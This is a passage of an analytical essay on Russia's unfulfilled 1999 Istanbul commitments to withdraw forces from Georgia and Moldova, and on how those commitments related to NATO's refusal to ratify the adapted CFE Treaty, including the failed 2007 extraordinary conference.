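In November 2007, a week after the last train left Batumi, the Georgian Foreign Ministry complained that Gudauta was "still functioning", according to RIA Novosti's *Georgia says Russia failed to fulfill military pullout obligation* (2007). Georgia's complaints in 2001 and 2007 were about soldiers and buildings, so Russia had probably removed its heavy weapons. Even so, the Russian Foreign Ministry dated their removal to 2001, after the deadline for equipment. Russia had also promised to withdraw the whole base, but by its own account it kept a unit and some installations there, so it fulfilled that promise only in part at best.

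The war of August 2008 made the argument over withdrawal pointless. Russia fought Georgia, recognised Abkhazia and South Ossetia as independent states, and established permanent bases in both, including one at Gudauta in Abkhazia. Russia justifies the bases by the consent of the two local governments, but Georgia regards both regions as its own territory and has not consented.

### Moldova: weapons, trains and the Kozak plan

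In the last talks before the Istanbul summit, Russia wanted until 2005 to leave Moldova, but foreign diplomats gradually persuaded it to accept the end of 2002. RFE/RL (1999) put the number of Russian soldiers there at 2,600. Russia withdrew hardly anything for more than a year after the summit. Early in 2000 the United States offered $30 million towards the cost of withdrawal if the Transnistrian authorities in Tiraspol cooperated, and several other countries later paid into a voluntary OSCE fund for the same purpose. The OSCE states took months to settle the financial arrangements, and Dunay believes that Russia used the delay as a pretext.

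The head of the OSCE mission in Moldova signed a document in Moscow on the use of the fund shortly before the treaty's review conference opened on 28 May 2001. Russia began destroying heavy weapons in June. By 14 November, more than six weeks ahead of the deadline, it had disposed of all its treaty-limited equipment in Moldova. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Finishes Weapons Reductions in Moldova* (2001) counts 364 items: 108 tanks, 131 armoured combat vehicles and 125 pieces of artillery. Russia destroyed all the tanks, 83 of the vehicles and 48 of the artillery pieces, and moved the rest back to Russia.

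Russia met local resistance as it scrapped the weapons. On 19 July 2001, members of groups tolerated by Transnistria's leaders forced their way into the OSCE office in Tiraspol. The authorities also began legal proceedings against the Russian commander, General Valery Yevnevich, for his part in the scrapping, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Broken Promises Behind, Looming Hurdles Ahead*. Critics of Russia object that the total of 364 covers only weapons that Russia acknowledged as its own. Jamestown Foundation's *Moscow Presses for CFE Treaty Ratification* accuses the Russian military of handing other weapons to separatists in Transnistria, Abkhazia and South Ossetia.

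Russia still had to remove its troops and about 42,000 tons of weapons and ammunition, mainly from the Cobasna depot in Transnistria. After an election in the region in December 2001, the Tiraspol authorities banned military trains. The OSCE fund had meanwhile collected more than seven million euros for three contracts. In April 2002, a detonation chamber for destroying old ammunition at Cobasna arrived from the United States (OSCE, 2002). Two and a half months later it was still in storage, and a second device was about to be stored as well, because Tiraspol had not agreed to let the work begin.

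Trains started to leave again in October 2002. Seven people from the OSCE checked one that left on 4 October with 26 wagons, four of them loaded with rockets. Another ammunition train left that month. A third train, on 6 November, carried army vehicles and building materials but no ammunition, according to the OSCE (2002). By December, Dunay knew of only six trains, probably including some that carried cargo other than ammunition. He said the withdrawal might take decades to finish at that pace.

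Russia had by then missed the deadline. At an OSCE ministerial meeting in Porto that December, it tried to postpone the date to the end of 2005. The other governments got it to say it intended to finish by 31 December 2003, and in return they accepted the words "provided necessary conditions are in place". Moldova declared separately that these could only be technical conditions. The wording gave Russia room to make its withdrawal depend on a settlement of Transnistria's political status, as it had been trying to do.

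Most of the ammunition ever removed from Cobasna left in the fifteen months or so after that meeting. The removal had "barely been started" as late as December 2002, according to the Arms Control Association's *An Extra Year for Russian Withdrawal from Moldova*. Neukirch (2006), in *Managing the Crises*, counts 22,000 tons of ammunition, eleven trainloads of military equipment and more than 1,300 troops withdrawn after 1999.

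Russia was working on the political side too. At Moldova's request, Dmitry Kozak, the deputy head of President Putin's administration, negotiated a plan for a federal Moldova during 2003. He dealt with Moldovan and Transnistrian representatives outside the regular talks, in which the OSCE and Ukraine were mediators beside Russia. In November, when the text was finished, both Kozak and the Moldovan authorities asked the OSCE to endorse it. Neukirch lists the objections that several member states raised:

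- The plan did not clearly divide powers between the central government and the regions.
- Transnistria would have had an effective veto in the Senate until at least 2015.
- There was no satisfactory system of international guarantees.

President Vladimir Voronin also faced strong opposition at home and decided at the last minute not to sign. Russia's foreign minister blamed "pressure from certain states and organizations".

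The last ammunition train left Cobasna on 25 March 2004, four months after Voronin's refusal, according to IPN's *Another 20,000 tonnes of Soviet munitions need to be removed from Moldova*. The timing suggests that Russia stopped because the plan had failed, but in November 2004 a Russian deputy defence minister, Vladimir Isakov, said further removal was impossible because Moldova had not signed a 100-million-dollar agreement to help Transnistria with its debt for Russian gas. Interfax's *Russian military property won't leave Transdniestria in 2004* (2004) also quotes him as saying that Russia was technically ready to remove the rest in six to eight months, with 45 trains of 20 cars each. Neukirch thought it would take less than six months, so the remaining obstacles were political.

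In July 2004 Transnistrian militia stormed a school in Tiraspol that taught in the Latin script, and Moldova suspended its part in the settlement talks. A year later, Moldova's parliament adopted a law under which negotiations on Transnistria's status could begin only after the region's demilitarisation and democratic elections. It had already defined demilitarisation to include the departure of Russian troops. Russia, however, wanted a settlement before it withdrew them.

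### What remains in Transnistria

The dispute over Russia's military presence in Transnistria concerns peacekeepers, depot guards and stored munitions. Governments often refer to these together as "Russian forces", but Russia justifies each differently.

The peacekeepers belong to a joint operation that began with the 1992 ceasefire. According to Jamestown Foundation's *NATO and GUAM Countries Hold Firm at CFE Treaty Review Conference*, Russia argued in 2006 that its troops were in Moldova under arrangements between the two countries. Moldova's parliament had asked in 2005 for international observers with an OSCE mandate to replace the operation. There is a separate dispute over whether the 1999 promise covered the peacekeepers.

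The depot guards belong to what Russia calls its Operational Group, the remnant of the Soviet 14th Army. They have a weaker claim to stay because Russia has formally stated that they are there to protect the ammunition at Cobasna. Russia can use that justification only as long as it keeps the ammunition there.

About 20,000 tons of munitions remain, but that figure is old. RFE/RL's *OSCE Visits Russian Military Depot In Transdniester* (2006) reports that more than thirty OSCE ambassadors visited the depot on 13 November 2006, the organisation's first access since March 2004. An adviser to the OSCE mission later told IPN that the mission had been unable to check quantities or safety since 2006 and knew of no further removal or destruction. In Moldpres' *Some ammunition at Cobasna depot from Transnistrian region to be destroyed* (2019), Neukirch, by then head of the OSCE mission, said that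 some of the stock was too dangerous to move and would have to be destroyed on the spot.

Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky estimated that between 1,000 and 1,500 Russian troops were in Transnistria as of February 2025, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Moldova's call for Russian troop withdrawal from Transnistria*. He leads a country at war with Russia, and his estimate does not separate peacekeepers from guards, but it is plausible. If Russia had 2,600 soldiers there in 1999 and withdrew somewhat more than 1,300 of them, just under 1,300 would have been left in 2005. The size of the garrison seems to have changed little since then.

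Moldova is still pressing for Russian troops to leave. At a meeting of south-eastern European defence ministers in Bled, Slovenia, from 30 November to 1 December 2026, representatives of 16 countries signed a declaration calling for the unconditional withdrawal of Russian troops and equipment from Transnistria. The word "unconditional" matters to Moldova because of what happened in Porto. Moldova's defence ministry said the group's declaration had included Moldova alongside Ukraine and Georgia for the first time. Ghenadie Cojocaru, Moldova's state secretary for defence policy, told the meeting that the Russian presence and repeated violations of Moldovan airspace were direct threats. Earlier in the year, President Maia Sandu had said that Moldova was working with its European partners to reintegrate the region peacefully, and she credited Ukraine with keeping the Russian army away from Moldova's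 borders.

| Promise of 1999 | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia: cut equipment to 153 tanks, 241 armoured combat vehicles and 140 artillery systems | 31 December 2000 | Kept on time |
| Georgia: remove equipment from Vaziani, Gudauta and the Tbilisi repair facilities | 31 December 2000 | Russia reports removal, but dates it to 2001 for Gudauta |
| Georgia: disband and withdraw the Vaziani base | 1 July 2001 | Kept on time |
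| Georgia: disband and withdraw the Gudauta base | 1 July 2001 | Disputed; Russia declared it closed but kept a unit there, and has had a permanent base there since the 2008 war |
| Georgia: finish talks on Batumi and Akhalkalaki | End of 2000 | Agreements in May 2005 and March 2006; Russia handed over both bases in 2007 |
| Moldova: withdraw or destroy treaty-limited equipment | End of 2001 | Kept early, on 14 November 2001 |
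| Moldova: withdraw all forces | End of 2002, then an intention to finish by 31 December 2003 | Not kept; about half the troops left, and about 20,000 tons of munitions remain |

### What the timing suggests

Dunay noticed that Russia tended to act in Moldova just before important OSCE meetings. Three trainloads of equipment left on the eve of the Istanbul summit, and another left in time for the ministerial meeting of November 2000. Russia finished disposing of the treaty-limited equipment less than three weeks before the next ministerial meeting, and activity rose again in the weeks before the Porto meeting. Russia evidently wanted to look compliant when other governments were watching, and some of these steps were little more than gestures. But the pattern does not explain why so much ammunition left in 2003.

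NATO's condition on ratification does not explain the timing very well either. It had not changed between November 2002 and May 2005, when Russia agreed to leave Batumi and Akhalkalaki. In that time a new government had come to power in Georgia, after the protests of 2003, and had regained control of Adjara, the region around Batumi. Kakachia argues that Russia now had to reckon with a Georgian blockade of both bases, which had in any case lost their military value. RIA Novosti attributed the early finish to rising tension between the two countries. NATO's condition may still have added to the pressure on Russia to leave.

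The destruction of weapons in Moldova began within weeks of the agreement on the OSCE fund, which suggests that the payment dispute had delayed it or at least given Russia an excuse to wait. A year later the fund had money and equipment ready, but nothing happened at Cobasna because Tiraspol would not cooperate.

It is harder to judge how far Tiraspol could stop Russia. In 2001 its leaders wanted to keep some of the tanks and armoured vehicles, but Russia scrapped them anyway. Their ban on military trains then held for much of 2002. The ban may have been more effective because a garrison can cut up tanks inside its own gates but needs a railway to move ammunition. In Porto the OSCE's ministers attributed the delay only "in part" to the Transnistrian authorities, and Dunay attributes the rest to Russia.

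In Georgia, Russia gave up its bases in areas that the Georgian government controlled but stayed at Gudauta, which is in separatist territory. Moldova fits this pattern less well, because Russia removed more than half of the munitions from Cobasna, which is also in separatist territory, before it stopped.

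## Were the withdrawals part of the treaty bargain or a separate matter?

In October 1999, a month before the Istanbul summit, Moldova's government said it would not separate the new arms treaty from the issue of Russian troops on its soil. The Russian Foreign Ministry answered on 23 October that the troops were a bilateral issue, and that tying them to ratification of a treaty among thirty states would "certainly not find understanding" among the others. Wilcox's dissertation *The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2020), which draws heavily on Russian sources, calls this forecast incorrect. NATO's members made the same link, and Russia kept rejecting it until it suspended the treaty in 2007. Both sides based their arguments on the Istanbul texts, and Russian officials sometimes departed from their government's position.

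### Putin's legal objection

In his annual address to parliament on 26 April 2007, President Putin said that the treaty "is not linked with the Istanbul agreement from a legal point of view". Civil.ge's *Putin Imposes Moratorium on CFE Treaty* also quotes his complaint that NATO members were avoiding ratification "under false pretexts" and using the delay to deploy bases near Russia's borders.

Putin was right about the law, because no article of the adapted treaty requires the withdrawals. The commitments are political, and Kühn finds that they are not an integral part of the treaty and that there is no means of enforcing them. Supporters of NATO's position often treated them as part of the treaty. In 2006 the Jamestown Foundation wrote that the commitments "form an integral part" of it, and Civil.ge, a Georgian news site, listed the withdrawals among its requirements.

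But the objection proves less than Putin wanted. A government that signs a treaty subject to ratification may legally ratify it late or never, whatever its reasons, so NATO's members broke no rule of treaty law by refusing, even without a legal link between ratification and the withdrawals. They still needed a political justification, which they sought in how the treaty had come about.

### The package

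NATO's members argued that Russia's promises and the treaty were parts of one settlement. After the treaty's review conference in June 2001, the US State Department said that ratification would be possible only if Russia complied with the agreed limits in a way consistent with the Final Act and the Summit Declaration. The Declaration mattered because it contains Russia's promise to withdraw all its forces from Moldova. By December 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell was calling the Istanbul commitments "a prerequisite" for ratification, in a speech that Dunay quotes. Eurasia Daily Monitor's *The Istanbul Summit and NATO's Two Flank Struggle over CFE*, a piece of advocacy from May 2004, describes the treaty and the commitments as "twin parts of the package" approved at the summit. It also asserts that the allies had "always" made ratification conditional on the withdrawals, but the alliance's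 communiqués of December 1999 contradict this.

Russia denied that any such package existed. In January 2003 Alexander Yakovenko, the Foreign Ministry's spokesman, described the promises as bilateral agreements with Georgia and Moldova that had "no bearing on the CFE Treaty". He accused some NATO countries of turning to this condition after they had no complaints left about the flanks.

The negotiating record does not support his use of the word "bilateral". All thirty states addressed Russia's talks with Georgia and Moldova in their decision of 30 March 1999 on how to adapt the treaty. Kühn quotes paragraph 14.2.7 of that decision, under which the resulting arrangements would take effect "at the entry into force of the new Treaty" or by a date given in it. Russia and Georgia cited the paragraph at the start of their joint statement, Annex 14 of the OSCE's *Final Act of the Conference of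 the States Parties* (1999), and confirmed there that they would properly implement the adapted treaty.

Russia and Moldova had concluded a bilateral withdrawal agreement in October 1994, but the Final Act contains no joint statement by the two governments. Instead, the thirty states themselves recorded Russia's new promise in it. Wilcox reports that a dispute over the wording of the promise kept the whole negotiation in doubt until the last moment. Colonel General Leonid Ivashov, who headed international cooperation at the Russian Defence Ministry, said that other delegations had to intervene before the Moldovans would accept the text. The dispute nearly stopped the thirty states from signing, so it surely had some bearing on what they signed.

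The adapted treaty also refers to the promises outside its preamble. According to Wilcox, the Protocol on Territorial Ceilings refers explicitly to the "political commitments" appended to the Final Act, and footnotes to the tables of ceilings connect most of those commitments to the treaty's text. By calling them political, the drafters kept them out of the treaty's legal obligations, which is consistent with Putin's narrower point, but they still chose to link most of them to the ceilings.

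Russian officials themselves described the withdrawals as part of a package when they wanted the Duma to ratify the treaty. Vladislav Chernov, Russia's representative in the Joint Consultative Group, wrote in 2002 that the Istanbul obligations were "purely political" but also "part of a package constituting an adapted-CFE unified regime". General Andrey Nikolayev, the chairman of the Duma's defence committee, said nearly the same that year. Wilcox finds it contradictory to claim that the obligations were outside the treaty but part of its regime. In August 2000 the Russian military press had called it logical for foreign governments to help pay for the withdrawal from Georgia, since Russia was carrying it out in accordance with the CFE Treaty.

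Chernov can be read more charitably. He listed only Russia's restraint around Kaliningrad and Pskov and the removal of heavy weapons from Georgia and Moldova, leaving out the Georgian bases and the departure of all troops from Moldova. Perhaps Russian diplomats thought the package covered the weapons but not the bases or soldiers, a reasonable position for a treaty that limits weapons.

Yakovenko, however, did not keep to that distinction. When Polish newspapers reported in February 2003 that the United States might move bases from Germany to Poland, he objected by citing a December 1998 NATO statement on stationing forces and several other political commitments, and called them all "an integral part of the adapted CFE Treaty". Five weeks earlier he had said that the promises to Georgia and Moldova had nothing to do with the treaty.

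### The promise to ratify quickly

Russia accused NATO's members of breaking their promise in the Final Act to move "expeditiously" on ratification. Russia's own promise about its weapons in Moldova is a few paragraphs away in the same document, and neither promise is legally binding. If Russia could hold NATO's members to a political commitment, it also owed the withdrawals. NATO's members had the same problem, because they insisted on one part of the Final Act while putting off another. The states did not make either promise expressly conditional on the other.

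The wording helps NATO a little. The states undertook to "facilitate completion" of national procedures, which is less than promising to ratify, and they set no date. Russia's withdrawals from Moldova and from two Georgian bases did have dates, and missing a date is easier to prove than moving too slowly. The states also said they were taking into account their commitment to implement "the Treaty and its associated documents". It would be a stretch for NATO to count the Final Act among those documents, since the Final Act defines "the Treaty" as the one signed in 1990, and the phrase most naturally means the papers that already accompanied that treaty.

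Russia was also slow to ratify the treaty. The ratification bill reached the Duma in February 2002, more than two years after the signing. That May *Krasnaya Zvezda*, the Russian armed forces' newspaper, advised the deputies to wait for NATO's Prague summit, where the alliance expected to invite the Baltic states to join. Wilcox thinks they took the advice, since hearings did not begin until 2004. Dunay agrees with the experts who said at the time that Russia would have a stronger case for urging other countries to ratify once it had done so itself.

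### What Russia had already done

Russia's most practical argument was that it had met every commitment that concerned the treaty. It declared that it had 1,294 tanks, 2,044 armoured combat vehicles and 1,557 artillery pieces on the flanks at the end of 2001, all within the limits agreed in Istanbul.

Those limits come from the adapted treaty, which was not in force. By Wilcox's figures, the rules that did apply allowed Russia only 1,380 armoured combat vehicles in that area, so it was still 664 over. The allies nevertheless measured Russia against the new limits, and Dunay observes that the parties had accepted the new flank rules in practice. Russia had therefore received one of its main gains from the bargain in advance.

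The allies also doubted Russia's count. Russia left out equipment that it classed, by its own definition, as unfit for combat, and it allowed no inspections in Chechnya. Dunay did not think this justified further delay, partly because nobody could have guaranteed the inspectors' safety there. NATO's leaders apparently agreed at Prague in November 2002, when they no longer mentioned Chechnya. Russia's argument about the flanks is sound for the period after that.

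After its March 2006 agreements with Georgia, Russia said it had nothing left to fulfil there. According to the Jamestown Foundation, it also maintained that the agreements were purely bilateral and that its 1999 promises had never been obligations. Its claim to have done enough is fair for the bases at Batumi and Akhalkalaki, where it had promised only to complete talks, but not for Gudauta, where it still kept a unit.

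The Jamestown Foundation complained about weapons handed to separatists, and also about those held by Armenian forces in and around Nagorno-Karabakh. If the complaint was right, it concerned the treaty directly, because the weapons should have counted toward some state's total. The foundation calls them "treaty-banned", although the treaty only limits numbers. Wilcox confirms that weapons outside the control of the Georgian, Moldovan and Azerbaijani governments troubled the negotiators in 1999. At the 2006 review conference, the Russian delegation refused to discuss them. Dunay sets the subject aside because the adapted treaty's entry into force did not depend on it.

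Russia justified the troops who remained in Moldova and at Gudauta by their function as peacekeepers or depot guards. At the 2006 conference it proposed a decision that most commitments in the Final Act were complete or in progress. Under this draft, the remaining ones had "no direct relevance to the CFE Treaty" and depended on the settlement of local conflicts. On that basis, the thirty states would start ratifying the adapted treaty and bring it into force in 2007.

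The draft conceded that some commitments in the Final Act were still open, but it attached a condition that the leaders had not accepted in Istanbul. In paragraph 19 of the Summit Declaration, which Wilcox quotes, they repeated their expectation of "an early, orderly and complete withdrawal of Russian troops from Moldova", without making it depend on a settlement or exempting peacekeepers. Wilcox adds that the Russian peacekeepers in Georgia and Moldova had no UN or OSCE mandate.

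Russia still had an argument about the peacekeepers in Moldova, because the leaders had praised the joint peacekeeping forces in the same Declaration. A diplomat could in good faith read the 1999 texts either way on those soldiers, but not on the depot guards, who were not part of the peacekeeping operation.

### The consent of the host state

At the 2001 review conference, Georgia and Moldova, which both had Russian troops on their territory, linked ratification to the commitments. The Georgian delegation warned that its parliament would not ratify the treaty unless they were fully implemented. Moldova said their "unconditional implementation" was of "paramount importance" for early ratification. For both countries, one of the treaty's main attractions was its new rule requiring host-state consent to foreign forces, but they would be ratifying it while Russian forces were on their territory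 without that consent.

Dunay argues that by keeping forces in Moldova, Russia broke its political promises and also violated Article 2 of the Agreement on Adaptation, which contains the consent rule. He finds it striking how rarely anyone made this point.

This goes too far. The agreement never entered into force, so strictly speaking nobody could violate it. The article Dunay quotes also covers only treaty-limited equipment, not soldiers with rifles or stores of old shells. In November 2001, Russia disposed of the last treaty-limited equipment it acknowledged having in Moldova, and Dunay concedes that the remaining forces did not necessarily have any.

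The Russian government understood the rule on host consent broadly. Two days before the adapted treaty was signed, Yeltsin approved the main provisions of the draft, which according to Wilcox required consent for "any presence of conventional armed forces on foreign territory". Chernov wrote in 2002 that the adapted treaty made a Russian military presence abroad depend on the host's consent, and that the principle would be difficult to disagree with even without the treaty. The 1990 treaty, which was in force throughout, already had a short clause on stationing.

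Chernov's remark weakens NATO's case as well as Russia's. If foreign troops need consent under general international law, Moldova could demand that Russia leave whether or not the new treaty existed, and ratifying it would not have meant giving up that claim. Dunay likewise calls the consent rule important but not revolutionary. Still, Moldova could reasonably doubt the value of a stronger written rule when Russia was ignoring the existing one.

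The argument from consent therefore does not prove a breach of the adapted treaty, but it does show that the withdrawals and the treaty dealt with the same subject, foreign forces in a state that did not want them. This is another reason Yakovenko's claim that the promises had no bearing on the treaty is wrong.

### Ratify first or wait?

NATO's remaining argument was tactical. Eurasia Daily Monitor warned that if the allies ratified first, they would lose a "significant lever" for getting Russian forces out of Georgia and Moldova. That lever depended on Russia's desire to limit what NATO could deploy in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which could accept such limits only by joining the adapted treaty once it was in force.

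Russia resented the delay because it left three of its neighbours outside all limits just as they joined NATO. Dunay reports that Defence Minister Sergei Ivanov was quoted as calling this Moscow's only real objection to their membership. Russia's armed forces were far stronger than those of the three countries, so it had no military reason to fear them. It was concerned about the allied forces they might host.

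The three governments replied that they could not join a treaty that was closed to them. An Estonian official said in 2002 that before the agreement entered into force there was "no way to join it", and Lithuania announced that it would apply as soon as it could. Their answer was correct, but it also supports the Russian complaint, because by then NATO's members were the main reason the adapted treaty was not in force.

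Eurasia Daily Monitor's own article shows a further weakness in the argument from leverage. It presents limits in the Baltic region as Russia's reward for leaving Georgia and Moldova, but it also warns that Moscow would use those limits to constrain allied defences and gain a voice in NATO's decisions. On this view, NATO would be better off withholding the reward, and the offer would lose much of its force once Russia suspected that NATO would never deliver it. Writing like this gave some basis to Putin's charge that the allies wanted "unilateral advantages".

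Dunay weighed the two courses most carefully, in a paper that he first gave at a conference in Moscow in December 2002 and later updated for publication. He called NATO's approach "static" because it required full and verified compliance before ratification. The "dynamic" alternative was to ratify at once and reward Russia for the large steps it had already taken. He thought both defensible but preferred the second, for these reasons:

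- Conventional arms control in Europe no longer mattered enough strategically to justify a rigid stand.
- Ratification in all thirty states would take a long time in any case, and NATO could keep up gentle pressure meanwhile.
- A single signatory in one of the conflict zones could still keep the treaty from entering into force.
- Once in force, the treaty would be open to NATO's new members.

The third reason addresses the fear that ratifying would give up leverage over Russia. Even if every ally had ratified, Russia would still have needed the Georgian and Moldovan parliaments to approve the treaty. But Dunay warned that if Georgia and Moldova were the last to hold out, the pressure to give way would shift from Russia to these much weaker countries. He called that outcome "unfortunate" and did not offer a way to prevent it. NATO's members could perhaps have promised to support the two countries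 in the meantime, although such promises tend to weaken when thirty governments want a treaty to take effect.

Dunay also judged the three conflicts separately. He thought the war in Chechnya no longer justified delay. In Moldova, only the consent rule still connected the conflict to the treaty, and he did not think that was enough to hold up entry into force until a final settlement. He called Georgia the key to entry into force, because the dispute over the bases was inseparable from the treaty and of strategic interest to both Russia and the United States. Russia left the two disputed bases in 2007, so by his reasoning Gudauta was the main remaining reason to wait at the end of that year.

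He judged the risks less well. He doubted that Russia's dissatisfaction would lead to decisive action. He wrote that leaving the treaty would take great courage, and thought it highly unlikely that Russia would then rearm on a large scale, given the financial and political costs. Russia suspended its application of the treaty in 2007 without starting a large rearmament, and the argument over Moldova continued.

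### The Duma's conditions

The Duma's 2004 statement, reproduced in the Dutch Treaty Database, shows that Russia also tied the treaty to other matters. It names events that might lead Russia to act against the treaty, and several of them are breaches of political commitments. Russia considered commitments of this kind legally separate from the treaty when Georgia and Moldova invoked them.

The deputies listed Annexes 1 to 4 and 7 to 11 of the Final Act, which contain the pledges on ceilings made by the Czech Republic, Germany, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia, all NATO members by December 2004. They left out Annexes 6 and 12, which contain similar pledges by Belarus and Ukraine, and Annex 14, Russia's joint statement with Georgia. They added two other political documents, NATO's declaration of December 1998 and the military section of the NATO-Russia Founding Act of 1997. Russia reserved the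 right to respond under the treaty if a NATO government broke its pledge by raising its ceilings, or if the alliance broke its assurances on stationing.

Russia set further terms on the Baltic region and on new members in general. States that joined the treaty were to accept "additional commitments" on the level of forces on their territory and on how far they could temporarily exceed it. The parties were to negotiate the conditions for the Baltic states' accession as soon as the adapted treaty was in force.

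In another clause the deputies declared that other countries' reservations would not apply to Russia if they restricted its rights under the agreement or conflicted with the Duma's own statement. This seems to rule out an obvious compromise, in which a NATO parliament ratified the treaty with a reservation about Moldova.

The two sides' linkages differed. Most of the Duma's terms concerned ceilings, deployments and accession, the usual subjects of an arms treaty. Russia also ratified the treaty with its terms attached, whereas NATO's members withheld ratification. But Russia linked less closely related matters too. In October 2006, according to the Jamestown Foundation, Duma leaders told NATO's secretary general that they might delay a separate agreement on the legal status of visiting forces if the allies kept delaying the adapted treaty. Putin's moratorium of April 2007 also made Russia's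 observance of a treaty already in force depend on every NATO country ratifying a different text.

### Arms control as a hostage

Western critics of NATO's policy mostly accepted that Russia had broken promises, but they objected to the consequences of insisting that it keep them. Kühn writes that the CFE Treaty became "hostage" to unresolved conflicts and to national agendas, mainly American ones. He asks why the allies made the most successful conventional arms control agreement in the world depend on two regional disputes. When he wrote in 2009, Russia's suspension had already ended its exchange of data and the inspections of its forces. He feared new arms races, above all in the Caucasus.

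Dunay had used the same word earlier, warning that the treaty might be "taken hostage in the long run" unless somebody showed flexibility over Georgia. He also suspected that one state, plainly the United States, had a hidden agenda of containing Russia while it was weak. He inferred this because he thought the declared reasons for delay had mostly lost their force, and he gave no direct evidence.

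SIPRI wrote after the suspension that European allies had aligned themselves with the United States on the policy while looking for ways out "inconsistently and belatedly".

The hostage metaphor implies that the treaty had no part in the dispute over withdrawals. It fits Georgia and Moldova poorly, because they were parties to the treaty, with ceilings on their own territory, and Russian forces there were among the reasons they cared about it. Kühn leaves out Russia's policy towards its neighbours, which makes the two disputes look less connected to the treaty than they were for the people living with them. His criticism is stronger for countries such as Italy or Denmark, which had no unwanted foreign troops on their soil and gave up inspections and predictable limits in their own region for the sake of withdrawals elsewhere. His criticism also grew stronger over time, because the promises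 still unmet were the ones least connected to the treaty.

### How related was the condition?

The withdrawals were not all equally close to the treaty, and both sides tended to argue as if they were.

| Promise | Where the states recorded it | Connection to the adapted treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Cut Russian weapons in Georgia | Final Act, Annex 14 | Direct: the numbers are the treaty's own allowance for temporary deployments |
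| Remove Russian weapons from Moldova | Final Act | Direct: the treaty counts these weapons |
| Close Vaziani and Gudauta | Final Act, Annex 14 | Close: the joint statement cites the decision on adapting the treaty, though no article covers bases as such |
| Complete talks on Batumi and Akhalkalaki | Final Act, Annex 14 | Partial: weapons there would need Georgia's consent, but Russia did not promise to close the bases |
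| Withdraw all forces from Moldova | Summit Declaration, which the Final Act cites | Indirect: the principle of consent applies, but the treaty does not count soldiers |
| Clear the ammunition from Transnistria | Summit Declaration, as part of the withdrawal | Slight: the treaty does not count ammunition |

Russia's Istanbul promises were political, so no government could enforce them through the treaty. The promise to ratify quickly was also political, so NATO's members broke no legal duty by waiting. The texts did not make ratification conditional on the withdrawals, but they did not rule out such a condition either. They also left open whether Russia's peacekeepers in Moldova had to leave.

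NATO's condition was related to the treaty bargain of 1999, but the connection had become much looser by the end of 2007. The negotiators dealt with Russia's forces in Georgia and Moldova in the decision that shaped the adapted treaty, Russia and Georgia cited that decision in their joint statement, and Russian officials called the promises part of a package when it suited them. But Russia carried out the promises most closely connected to the treaty first. By the end of 2007, apart from Gudauta, NATO was withholding ratification over some 1,300 soldiers and about 20,000 tons of old munitions, none of which the treaty limited.

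## Why did the attempts to break the deadlock fail?

In the April 2007 speech in which he denied any legal link between the treaty and the withdrawals, President Putin also proposed to force the issue by having Russia stop carrying out the CFE Treaty until every NATO country had ratified the adapted version. He was not consistent. Wilcox points out that he also offered to take the matter to the NATO-Russia Council first, and to "examine the possibility" of dropping Russia's obligations only if that failed. Governments then tried to settle the dispute at a conference in June, through an American offer in the autumn, and in a new round of talks in 2010 and 2011.

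### The conference of June 2007

By then Russia wanted more than ratification. On 27 March its delegation to the Joint Consultative Group repeated its complaint that the 1990 treaty was "hopelessly outdated", and added that the adapted treaty was becoming outdated too, especially its flank limits on Russia.

On 28 May Russia asked the Netherlands to convene all thirty parties. Article XXI, reproduced in the OSCE's *Extraordinary Conference of the States Parties to the CFE Treaty* (2007), lets any party demand such a conference if it considers that "exceptional circumstances" have arisen, for example because a state has announced that it will leave its group of states or join the other one. Russia's first grievance was that Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland, Romania and Slovakia had joined NATO but refused to change groups under the treaty, which was close to the article's example.

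Russia listed five more grievances:

- NATO's enlargement had taken its members over the treaty's group limits.
- The United States planned to station forces in Bulgaria and Romania.
- NATO's members had not ratified quickly, as they had promised in Istanbul.
- The Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia had not lowered their territorial ceilings.
- The Baltic states were outside the treaty, which made it harder for Russia to keep its promise of restraint in its north-west.

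The complaint about slow ratification was stronger than the one about ceilings, which was weak, at least against the Czechs and Hungarians, because their pledges had been conditional.

The conference opened in Vienna on 12 June. Anatoly Antonov, the Foreign Ministry's senior arms control official, led the Russian delegation and brought six demands that Russia had already put to the Joint Consultative Group. The 22 allies that were parties to the treaty replied with a draft final document. NATO's *CFE Extraordinary Conference concludes* (2007) reprints the draft and the allies' closing statement.

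| Russia's demand | The allies' answer in June 2007 |
|---|---|
| Bring Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania into the treaty | They could apply once the adapted treaty was in force; an informal meeting in Germany would look at procedures |
| Cut the permitted and actual weapons of NATO members, to offset enlargement | No offer |
| Abolish the flank limits on Russian territory by a political decision | No; the allies wanted to preserve the flank regime |
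| Agree on what "substantial" forces means, and show restraint meanwhile | No definition, only a general promise not to undermine the adapted treaty |
| Bring the adapted treaty into force, or apply it provisionally, by 1 July 2008 | Entry into force as early as possible, without a date; nothing on provisional application |
| Agree on terms for new members and modernise the treaty further | Informal talks on accession; a review of the treaty after entry into force |

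The fourth demand went back to 1997, when NATO said in its Founding Act with Russia that it did not intend to station "substantial combat forces" permanently in new member states. Nobody had defined the phrase. The thirty states would have needed a separate agreement to apply the adapted treaty provisionally, as the fifth demand proposed.

According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Wants a Wholly Different Treaty on Conventional Forces in Europe*, Western governments had expected that Russia would demand ratification and that they would look for a creative way round the remaining troops, particularly those in Moldova. Russia's programme went further, though the foundation exaggerated in calling it an almost total rewrite of the 1999 text. Three of the demands (entry into force, accession of the Baltic states and a definition of "substantial") came from the bargains of 1997 and 1999,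 but lower NATO totals and the end of the flank limits would have changed the treaty that Russia had ratified in 2004. Turkey and Norway, which had pressed for the flank limits, had no reason to give them up in a four-day conference.

In their draft, the allies acknowledged "important progress" on the Istanbul commitments and proposed a second conference that autumn and a joint seminar on carrying out the adapted treaty. But they did not say which commitments were still open or what would satisfy them, and they promised no date for ratification. Russia maintained that it had already fulfilled every commitment relevant to the treaty, so a pledge to fulfil "all remaining commitments" left the dispute unresolved. In the closing hours, according to the Jamestown Foundation, Moldova and Georgia joined NATO in repeating that ratification required a complete withdrawal from Moldova and an internationally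 certified closure of Gudauta.

The conference ended on 15 June without a joint statement. Antonov complained that "no one listened to us," according to *Russia fails in arms treaty overhaul* (2007), an Associated Press report carried by The Financial Express.

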